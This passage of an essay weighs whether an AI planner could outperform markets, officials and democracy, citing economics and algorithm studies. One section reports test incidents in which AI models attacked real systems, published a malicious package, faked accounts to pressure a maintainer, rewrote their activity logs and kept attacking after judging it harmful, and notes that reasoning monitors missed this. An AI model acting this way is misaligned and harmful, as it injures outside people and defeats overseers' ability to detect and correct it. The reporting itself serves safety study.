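| The people who build and run it do not bend it | The people could be different | Engineers, contractors and ministers with interests of their own |
| People comply | The people could be different | Tax evaders, lobbyists, and citizens who reject its authority |
| Someone finds its errors | Free lunch | Auditors who cost money and may understand less than the system does |

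People easily overlook compliance because they imagine that everyone would follow good orders without enforcement. Suppose the planner correctly works out that crews on one coast can catch 1,000 tons of fish a year without depleting the stock. Each crew still gains by landing a little extra at night. If the crews together land 300 tons too many, the planner can pay for inspectors and courts, or it can cut the quota to 700 tons, which penalizes the honest crews. The ideal leaves out both the expense of enforcement and the harm to honest crews.

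All six assumptions are also much less likely to be true than any one of them. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, all six would be true only about 53% of the time. This figure does not estimate how likely a real planner is to govern well. The chances are probably not independent, since a planner with bad aims might also hide its errors. And a planner that fell somewhat short on all six might still do better than a legislature, whose members are often ignorant, self-interested and slow to admit mistakes.

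### How present models behave

No AI has governed a country, so the closest evidence about a planner's aims is how advanced models behave on long tasks with little supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given it access.

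In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers then showed fresh copies of the model the computer outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

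Anthropic identified two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Claude Opus 4.7 was reckless in a different way. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the attack was within the rules because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to continue.

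The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Scientific American adds that when someone challenged the model, it edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had found no concealment in its own four cases.

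In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's judgments guided its actions. On a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They asked the model about each version, and separately let it continue the task in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and outside the test. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

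Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected someone was testing its alignment.

A government choosing a planner might ask each candidate whether it would cut off a village's water to meet a budget target. All the candidates might answer excellently, but the experiment suggests that such answers can be a poor guide to what the same system does many hours into a difficult task.

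The incidents also bear on whether anyone would find a planner's errors. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. Pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe, which fits METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods. In July, Anthropic had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it changed its mind after a longer investigation.

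This evidence comes from an unusual setting, in which the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's products. Anthropic found no sign that they pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. Newer models did better in a re-creation of the conditions. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But these were simulations, and a model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently when the stakes are real.

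The figures also don't cover people, and officials sometimes pursue a target at the public's expense too. Learning whether they do so more or less often than AI systems would require giving them comparable tasks. The incidents are stronger evidence for the narrower claim that a capable developer can release a system without knowing how it will behave under pressure.

### An AI that obeys one person

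A developer could try to avoid the problem of giving an AI good aims by building one that does what it is told. The aims of whoever gave the orders would then matter instead. That could be one person or a small group with no need to answer to anyone else, since a superintelligence might be able to defeat any opposition.

Optimists about this arrangement accept that absolute rulers have a terrible record, but blame it on insecurity, greed and bad information. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no rivals to terrorize. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalized the Congo for its rubber, and a ruler with unlimited robot labor would have no such motive. In 1959, a Soviet regional party chief promised to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production later collapsed. An honest AI adviser would have warned Moscow. Generosity would also require little sacrifice. If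 AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, a ruler who gave away 1% of it would be giving away as much as the whole world produces today.

Critics draw the opposite lesson from Leopold. He treated the Belgians, who had some power over him, far better than the Congolese, who had none. A ruler who needs nobody's labor has no economic reason to keep people healthy or educated. It is also doubtful that the AI would give honest advice, because rulers often prefer advisers who agree with them, and this ruler could order the AI to agree. If there were several such rulers, those who spent the least on their subjects would have the most left to compete with the others.

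The optimists come close to Demsetz's third fallacy, since they replace the rulers people have had with one who asks for criticism and learns from it. Many people might become that sort of ruler if they had nothing to fear, but the winner of a struggle for control is not a random member of the population. If 95 of every 100 people would rule kindly, and each of the other five is ten times as likely to win as each of the 95, the chance of an unkind ruler is 50 in 145, or about 34%, compared with 5% if the ruler were chosen at random.

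Optimists have a better argument against the alternative. If millions of people each had an AI that could invent weapons, a single vicious owner might do enormous damage, and preventing it might require watching everyone. Critics reply that defenses would improve too, so one AI could design a vaccine against a virus designed by another. They may be right about viruses, but a single kind of weapon without a defense could cause a disaster. Both sides are at least comparing arrangements that might exist, but they leave out others, such as declining to build such systems or giving an elected body control over who may use them and for what.

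### A ruler that only wants resources

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, drops the assumption of good aims. The superintelligence in the model gives no weight to human welfare. It wants resources, such as zinc for making paperclips, and people own the zinc.

If a government can punish theft, and doing so costs less than putting up with the theft, the AI will buy the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to whichever one takes less, so each AI has a reason to limit what it takes. The case closest to an AI planner is a single ruler that nobody can escape. It can seize everything now, after which people will produce little, or it can take a moderate share every year. Thompson shows that it will choose the yearly tax if

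δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI can seize in the first year, s is what it can seize in each later year, and T is the yearly tax. The discount factor δ measures the AI's patience. An AI with a δ of 0.9 values a ton of zinc next year as much as 0.9 tons today. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI will tax people as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself.

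Even an AI with only one chance to take something can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet. People could produce only what they need to live on until the AI paid them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is shortsighted. Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more inclined to plunder.

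The model is a good answer to the claim that only an AI's kindness could protect people from it. But the protection is weak, since people get nothing in return for the tax, and Thompson acknowledges that the ruler might enslave them and feed them enough to keep them productive. That may be better than extinction, but it is far worse than life under most elected governments.

The result also depends on human work remaining worth taxing. Thompson defends this with the theory of comparative advantage, under which an AI that was better than people at everything might still leave zinc to them and save its own computing power for harder problems. But people also occupy land and use energy. Suppose, in the example above, that the ruler could seize 100 this year, spend 150 on replacing the people with machines, and from next year collect 60 a year instead of 40 in tax. Replacing people is then worth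 more to the ruler if δ is above about 0.82. Thompson counts on patience to make the ruler safe, but in this version a ruler with a δ of 0.7 would tax people, and a more patient one with a δ of 0.9 would get rid of them.

### Could people judge the planner?

Even if a planner had excellent aims, people would need some way to find that out. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the usual ways of checking authority work only when the rulers' minds are roughly comparable to those of the people they rule. Rost imagines a fairly modest arrangement in which a superintelligence has authority over a limited field, such as verifying that countries obey a treaty, and at least tries to do its job. Human institutions can override it and must periodically renew its mandate.

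Rost asks whether this authority would be legitimate, accountable, open to correction, free of domination, confined to problems that lower levels of government cannot handle, and resilient to failure. Accountability and correction might improve with better technology. The failures on the other four tests come from the gap in ability itself, though Rost thinks better institutions could still address two of them. Several AIs could check one another so that one failure would not bring down the whole system, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. Those limits would be under constant pressure, because each success would tempt legislatures to hand over another field.

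Fixing the other two failures, of legitimacy and domination, would require new political theory. On one common view, power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for using it. Courts in Wisconsin have used a program called COMPAS to help judges estimate whether offenders will commit more crimes, and its maker keeps the method secret. Publishing the method would solve that problem, but no similar disclosure would help if a planner's reasoning were too complex for any human to understand. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are dominated, and therefore unfree, if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person is too kind to do it. Citizens who could not in practice overrule the planner would be dominated in this sense.

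Rost's most useful observation is that separate checks on power may start to fail together. Legislators can check a central bank by questioning its head, comparing inflation with the target, and replacing the head. Suppose each of three such checks misses one serious error in five. If they work independently, less than 1% of serious errors get past all three. But if all three depend on understanding the AI planner, they may miss the same errors, in which case 20% get through.

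Rost treats a proposal as inadequate if it fails any one of six tests, but grants that existing institutions do not pass all six perfectly. Rejecting AI authority on that basis alone would be following the nirvana approach. Rost considers the objection that democratic theory was bound to produce a negative result, and replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for instance, do fairly well on accountability. This is a reasonable defense of the tests, but it does not establish how much a failure matters. Some people would, for example, accept a government whose reasoning they could not follow if a planner halved deaths from disease.

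People might instead judge the planner by its results, as patients judge a surgeon whose techniques they don't understand. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but warns that the planner could influence the statistics used to judge it. Rost therefore suggests limiting such a system to fields where people can assess the outcomes. People can check a flood forecast within days, but a pension reform may take forty years to show its effects, and by then the planner would have changed so much else that nobody could say how retirees would have fared without it.

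## What have direct comparisons of AI with markets and officials found?

A fair comparison of an AI with a market or a government office gives both the same information. Suppose a city uses a simulation to test an AI taxi dispatcher against drivers who decide for themselves where to wait. If the AI has data on where the next passengers will appear and the drivers have to guess, the AI will probably do better. The city still won't know which would work better on real streets, where nobody has that data.

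The experiment in *Artificial Institutions* (2026) avoids this problem. AI models traded in markets of four buyers and four sellers under five sets of rules. Each agent knew only its own value or cost and what had happened in earlier periods of the same market. The values, the costs and the largest possible gain from trade were identical under every set of rules, so if one model did better under some rules than others, the cause was the rules or chance. A test that added an AI planner would have to hide the traders' values from the planner too.

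### What prices reveal

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) explains why the hidden information matters. Economists were then debating whether a planning board could replace markets. Hayek granted that if one mind knew everyone's wants and every available resource, finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic. But no single mind has this knowledge. Much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences in location or quality may matter to a decision.

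His example was tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of users economize without knowing why it rose. Suppose a cannery uses 10 tons a year. If a planning board asked the manager how much tin the cannery needed, the manager would honestly answer 10 tons. When the price doubles, the manager tries a thinner coating and finds that 7 tons is enough. The manager could not have reported this earlier because there had been no reason to find out.

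More computing power does not solve this problem by itself. A faster computer can work out a plan sooner, but if its data list the cannery's need as 10 tons, it will plan for 10. The board could instead charge canneries for tin and watch how they respond. The economist Oskar Lange proposed something similar, with planners setting prices, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. Hayek's argument therefore does not rule out every kind of planning, but any planner needs some way to get people to look for what they don't yet know and act on it.

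In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue against Hayek that AI can turn much local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy and use. For example, a shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from sales records.

They also model a company with N local managers, each running a site such as a café. Headquarters can keep track of K sites. Central direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that effort's original value that the manager could get without headquarters. If local knowledge can be transferred and the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

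λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.5. If headquarters can track only five cafés, λ has to exceed about 3.2. If AI lets headquarters track all ten, that threshold falls to 1.6. When local knowledge cannot be transferred, the model favors leaving ownership with the managers, as Hayek would have expected.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from companies, so it does not answer all of Hayek's argument. Walmart knows what ice cream costs because it buys from suppliers at market prices, and its customers can shop elsewhere. A planner for a whole economy would have no outside prices to use. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) argues that planning inside firms and governments works best within a competitive, price-guided economy, and that people may misreport what they know to a planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig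 also expect people to keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, at least for a while, and warn that centralization may weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills.

### A simulated planner that beat the market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports a simulation comparing a planner with two markets. Each simulated world had 150 industries in ten regions, 140 firms, and seven groups of people with different needs. A scoring program measured eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution. It combined them into a single loss under each of 25 sets of weights, because people disagree about which harms are worst.

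The planner began with an estimate of demand that was off by about 3% on average. It then calculated what each industry should produce from the equation

x = Ax + d

Here d is what final customers want, A lists the inputs that industries need from one another, and x is total output. Suppose steel is the only industry, making a ton of steel uses up 0.2 tons of steel, and customers want 80 tons. Then x = 0.2x + 80, so the industry has to make 100 tons. The planner solved the equation for all 150 industries together and gave priority to essential goods.

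In the ordinary market, firms chose their output according to expected profit, and prices rose or fell with shortages and surpluses over ten rounds. The "meta-market" had smoother prices and more backup supply. The planner had the lowest loss in every test:

| Test | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, first ten worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, five further worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
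| Average loss, 100 extra worlds | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 7.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

Another program searched for a mixture of cyberattacks, corruption and other disruptions that would make the planner do worse than the meta-market. It found none, although it tried only 18 steps in each of five kinds of world. In the closest case, the planner's loss under the least favorable weights was still about 4% lower than the meta-market's.

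Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is better, and lists the planner's advantages. The planner received the exact table of inputs, every industry's capacity, and a summary of each region's local information, the kind of knowledge Hayek thought a central planner could not collect. The firms had no such table, but they did not have to buy inputs, which may have made production too easy for them.

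A larger handicap was that the simulation assigned firms to industries at random. Each firm had a 149 in 150 chance of missing any particular industry, so with 140 firms about 59 industries should end up with none:

150 × (149/150)^140 ≈ 59

In the world that Fernández Salguero checked, 61 industries had no firms, and none could enter no matter how high prices rose. In a real town without a bakery, someone would probably open one. Backup and informal sources made up only part of the missing supply.

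The scoring helped the planner too. It fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so no test could have caught the planner abusing its power. It also ignored that industries use up some of one another's output. If a mill makes 100 tons of flour and bakeries use 60, only 40 are left for households, but the scoring program would count all 100 as available to them. The planner also had a rule for protecting essential supplies, whereas the markets had no rationing or emergency reserves.

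The planner had so many advantages that the results cannot show how much of its lead came from planning. The 100 extra worlds do not help, because they all had the same faults. A fairer test would let firms enter new industries at a cost and make the planner pay to build new factories as well. The simulation does support the narrower claim that this kind of arithmetic is not an obstacle for a planner, since solving the equations for 2,600 industries took less than a hundredth of a second.

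### An AI that corrects prices

In *Max*, Parson (2020) imagines an AI that runs an economy with unlimited computing power, but does not assume the AI has all the data it needs. In this economy, goods are still scarce, and people still work and choose what to buy.

In one version, Max tells every firm what it will receive and what it must produce. Parson thinks managers would exploit what Max cannot see, for instance by cutting quality or keeping some inputs for themselves. In another, Max sets prices and lets firms keep their profits, so managers have a reason to avoid waste. But to find the right prices, Max would need the information that people reveal by trading, and the best way to get it may be to let them trade.

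Parson therefore prefers a version in which Max starts from market prices and adds a tax or subsidy to each sale to correct for externalities. Suppose a farmer and a shop agree on $40 for a bag of fertilizer that will do $6 of damage to a river. Max adds $6 at the checkout, and the farmer buys the bag only if it is worth at least $46 to them. Max needs no information about the farm, but it does need to know the damage to the river, which no market price shows.

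This is Pigou's scheme of corrective taxes with an AI setting the taxes, and Demsetz's objection to assuming that the state knows the facts applies here too. Parson acknowledges that data are the weakest part of the scheme. A government could test a small version by letting an AI set the fertilizer tax in some river valleys and keeping the existing rules in others. It could then compare the condition of the rivers, farmers' costs and monitoring costs.

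### One shared agent or many separate ones

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested real AI agents on much smaller problems. It compared a single agent serving several people with teams in which each person had their own agent, using five advanced models and 77 scenarios. In some scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

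Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. The GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so a planner maximizing only the score would have had reason to encourage it.

These results support central planning less than they appear to, because the experimenters had solved much of Hayek's problem before the single agent started work. It received every user's request directly, and the users had no reason to exaggerate their needs. The teams were also not much like a market, because their agents drew on a common budget and did not buy and sell shares of it. A better test of markets would give each researcher a tradable allowance.

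With better rules, teams sometimes outperformed the single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent. In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and find new appointments for the patients they displaced. Opus 5 teams did both 70.5% of the time at first, and 95.3% after receiving firmer instructions about booking. The single agent did both 84.3% of the time, though it might have improved with similar instructions. When patients' details arrived over several calls, the agent handling a missed case usually had all the relevant facts and still failed to book the patient in time, so lack of information had not been the Opus 5 teams' main problem.

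### Judges and bail

Algorithms are easier to compare with officials than with markets, because an algorithm and an official can decide the same cases. Researchers have studied bail decisions the most. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or impose a condition such as cash bail. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody can observe whether they would have committed a crime after release, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

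Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between strict and lenient judges in New York City to address the lack of data on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behavior was known, and identified those an algorithm would have jailed first. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce pretrial misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more misconduct. These policies were simulated, and no judge had to follow them.

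*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, a judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses the defendant's age and criminal history.

Randomization lets researchers compare mistakes even when they cannot count all of them. Imagine 1,000 cases without recommendations and 1,000 with them, and suppose that in each group the same unknown number of people, X, would be rearrested if the judge released everyone:

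- Without recommendations, the judge imposes bail in 300 cases, and police rearrest 100 of the people released. Bail was needed in X − 100 cases, so it was unnecessary in 300 − (X − 100) = 400 − X.
- With recommendations, the judge imposes bail in 320 cases, and police rearrest 90 of the people released. Bail was unnecessary in 320 − (X − 90) = 410 − X.

The recommendations cause 10 more unnecessary bail decisions and 10 fewer mistaken releases, whatever X is. The total number of mistakes stays the same.

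In the real trial, too, the recommendations left the judge's error rate unchanged. The judge disagreed with the formula in slightly more than 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation, and in about 5.6 percentage points fewer after seeing it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the formula would have done worse than the judge if used alone, partly because it would have led to more unnecessary bail. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

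The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on a large number of local cases, while the Dane County formula is much simpler. Judges also differ from one another. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of a US city where judges could override an algorithm. Only a small fraction of the judges did better than the algorithm.

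Judges vary widely in how often they follow risk assessments. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that when an assessment recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. In New York City, an assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), judges agreed in about half of the nonviolent cases and less than a third of the violent ones. A judge may know something that the formula leaves out, so disagreement does not prove that the judge was wrong.

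Judges might do badly partly because they learn slowly, if at all, how their predictions turned out. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The participants did about as well as algorithms in one setting but worse on three other sets of data. The gap was especially large when they did not learn right away whether they had been correct.

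The ranking also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a judge's decisions in 1,000 cases include 150 unnecessary bail conditions and 100 wrongful releases, while a formula's include 220 and 80. If all mistakes count equally, the judge does better, with 250 to the formula's 300. If a wrongful release counts as four unnecessary conditions, the formula does slightly better, with 540 to the judge's 550.

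### Tax officials in Senegal

Two experiments in Senegal compared algorithms with tax officials and had opposite results. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied property valuation in the capital. They varied how much the valuations relied on officials or on algorithms, and compared the results with real estate assessors' values. The algorithms were more accurate and fairer, both between owners of similar properties and between owners of cheap and expensive ones. Fully rule-based valuation beat mixtures of rules and discretion. Officials did worse mainly because of limited knowledge rather than collusion. Taxpayers who owed the same amount did not mind if an algorithm had decided it.

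Senegal also let a risk-scoring algorithm choose half of a year's tax audits while inspectors chose the other half. The audits the algorithm chose were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion, and did not reduce corruption. An algorithm can estimate a building's value from features anyone can record, but a company that evades tax tries to keep the relevant facts out of the records. Experienced inspectors may have had the kind of local knowledge that Hayek described.

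### Can people supervise an algorithm?

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* that an agency considering an algorithm should compare it with the human procedure it would replace. Like Zhang, they point out that human decisions can also be opaque. Their approach applies Demsetz's test to public offices. By that test, the evidence from Senegal favors the algorithm for valuing property and the inspectors for choosing audits.

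People do not always make this comparison fairly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to rely on it or on a person. These participants were less likely to choose the algorithm than those who had not watched it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

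Many governments compromise by letting an algorithm recommend and an official decide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Officials may accept bad recommendations and override good ones. Their presence can also make a faulty system look safe, and the agency and the software vendor can blame them when it fails.

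This supports Zhang's objection to assuming that a human overseer would make fewer mistakes, but Green does not recommend leaving the decision to the algorithm. Green wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, provide evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval before they begin. The Dane County trial is an example of the evidence an agency would need.

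### Two governments that used AI

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software, officials and courts all contributed to the harm. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. From 2013, it used a risk-scoring algorithm to select applications for review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the algorithm treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the officials who reviewed the selected applications did not know why it had flagged them.

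Officials, not the algorithm, determined the penalty. They interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. A parent who had failed to pay a few hundred euros of the childcare bill could owe many thousands. Removing the algorithm would have spared some families from suspicion, but officials would still have applied the same rule to anyone they caught. Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. This oversight is a real advantage of a free press and an elected parliament, though it took years to help the families.

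Diella, Albania's AI "minister" for public tenders, has not yet produced evidence that AI handles tenders better or worse than officials do. The charges against the heads of the agency that developed it concern other tenders. Albania could learn more by randomly assigning tenders to a process that uses Diella or to the ordinary one, then comparing the number of bidders, the prices and the complaints that courts uphold.

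### Forecasting

Forecasting contests come closest to comparing people and AI when both lack the same information, because neither can look up the outcome of an event that has not happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports as a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

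An AI planner could therefore probably predict many events about as well as the best human forecasters, and better than most officials. Planning also requires predicting the effects of untried policies, and those predictions are harder to check. And a planner's forecasts can change the outcome. Hardly anyone notices when a contest entrant predicts that a bank will fail, but if the planner predicts it, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

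### Choosing the goals

In all of these comparisons, people had decided in advance what counted as success, whether that was a low score on eleven harms, an accurate property value or a correct forecast. They did not ask an AI to set a society's goals. In the invented bail example, the judge did better when all mistakes counted equally, but the formula did better when wrongful releases counted four times as much, and more data about defendants would not show which weight is right.

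A planner that chose such weights would also need to know how its decisions affected people, and prices would help little with that. Gogoll (2026) argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that ethical knowledge inside software companies is as dispersed as the economic knowledge Hayek described, but that nothing like a price brings it together. A developer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, and think of this only as a technical compromise. The manager who would see a privacy problem may never hear about it. An AI that read all the company's records might find this fact and point it out. Researchers could measure how often it did so, but they would have to agree on the right balance between privacy and speed before they could judge whether the AI then struck it.

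## Do markets and democracies remain the better real option?

None of those comparisons tested a whole society, and no experiment could cover the next few centuries. Goldstein and Salib instead rely on argument, asking whether each standard reason for preferring markets and elected government would still hold in a world with AI far more capable than people, explosive growth and settlements in space. They conclude that most would and that several would become stronger.

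Goldstein and Salib use Karl Marx as a cautionary example. Marx saw real trends in early industry, such as pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital in a few hands, and predicted a crisis that only a new kind of society could resolve. Industrial democracies built welfare states instead, and wages are now far higher. Goldstein and Salib think people who fear the AI transition may also be extending a trend without allowing for how voters and competitors will respond. The precedent is encouraging, but the workers who won those reforms had leverage because they could strike and their employers needed their labor.

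### What markets would still do

Goldstein and Salib grant that AI may become better than prices at combining information that somebody has already recorded. Like Hayek, they doubt that it could replace markets in getting people to discover what they previously had no reason to find out, as when a higher tin price leads a cannery to discover that it can use less tin. Their argument would be weaker if AI could reliably predict what people would choose.

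Markets also have to allocate goods well, which Goldstein and Salib think depends on how serious market failures become. One worry is that whoever reaches the resources of space first will own them forever. They reply that early owners rarely keep their advantage, because hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes and governments can break up monopolies. Neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel, for example, dominates its world market today. But breaking up a monopoly requires a government stronger than the monopoly, and a company with the best AI might not face one.

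They expect most externalities to stay local, as when a careless driver endangers only people nearby, and AI to make them easier to measure and tax. But carbon dioxide and epidemics already cross borders, and an AI catastrophe could too. They also expect AI to reduce transaction costs by making it easier to detect fraud and enforce contracts, so that people could settle more externalities by bargaining. But lower transaction costs would not stop residents from leaving their neighbors to pay for cleaner air.

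Markets also fail because investors care little about a future they will not live to see. People who expected to live for centuries would have more reason to care. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that such people might mostly invest in benefits for themselves, but think they would also fund research because they would eventually benefit from faster growth.

Goldstein and Salib's last argument for markets is that markets reward innovation. Firms profit when they invent something useful and lose customers when they stagnate. This advantage would disappear if people and AI ever ran out of things to invent, a possibility that Goldstein and Salib take seriously.

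### An ideal planner against an ideal market

They then imagine that this has happened, that AI has also solved the problem of gathering information, and that a superintelligent planner wants only to maximize welfare. Even this planner, they argue, could not "even in principle" produce a better outcome than the market. They rely on the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics:

1. The outcome of competition is Pareto-efficient if everything people care about has a market, no buyer or seller can influence prices, everyone knows what they are trading, and people would always like a little more of something.
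2. A society can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation by first redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. This requires further conditions. Roughly, there must be no economies of scale, people must prefer mixtures to extremes, and the government must redistribute through lump-sum transfers, which are taxes and payments that do not depend on anything a person can change.

Under these conditions, a planner could not improve on the market by Pareto's test. If the planner preferred a different distribution of wealth, a government could reach it with transfers and leave the rest to trade, so the ideal planner and the ideal market do equally well.

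When one of the theorems' conditions fails, an all-knowing planner can do better than the market. For example, if a factory pollutes a river and no market or tax makes it pay, the planner can order the right amount of cleaning. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that markets are generally inefficient when information is imperfect, even by a standard that allows for the imperfection. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the theorems do not apply where markets fail, and they expect AI to shrink the failures. But as long as any failures remain, the words "even in principle" are too strong.

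Lump-sum transfers are a further difficulty. Suppose a patient would pay $1,000 for an operation on a Saturday, and the surgeon values a free Saturday at $700. With no tax, they go ahead and share a gain of $300. With a 40% income tax, the surgeon would keep only $600, so the operation doesn't happen and the gain is lost. A lump-sum tax would not change the decision, because the surgeon would owe the same amount either way. But to set a fair one, the government would need to know how much each person could earn, and people would have reason to hide it.

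An all-knowing planner would know everyone's abilities. If the market's government does not, and has to rely on income taxes, the planner has an advantage that the theorems do not remove. The market can match the planner only if its government knows as much about people as the planner does, and such a government would already have much of what makes the planner ideal.

On the scale used earlier, the theorems give the ideal planner and the ideal market 100 each. A country whose actual markets and government score 70 cannot learn from them whether the AI it could actually install would score 50 or 85. Goldstein and Salib recognize this problem only for AI. They write that policy "cannot rest on the assumption of a perfect AI overlord" and that people have to decide under uncertainty. Demsetz's argument supports this, but it also implies that policy cannot rest on perfect markets. The arguments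 about information and innovation therefore support Goldstein and Salib's case for real markets better than the theorems do, because they do not require markets to be perfect.

### What elections would still do

Goldstein and Salib make one large concession about democracy. A traditional argument for voting is that a crowd is wiser than its members. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies, and their errors are independent, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. Goldstein and Salib expect this argument to weaken, because technology should make individual predictions very accurate, and voting would then improve on them less. Voters who rely on AI may also stop making independent errors. If all 101 ask the same system and follow its advice, the majority will be right as often as that system is.

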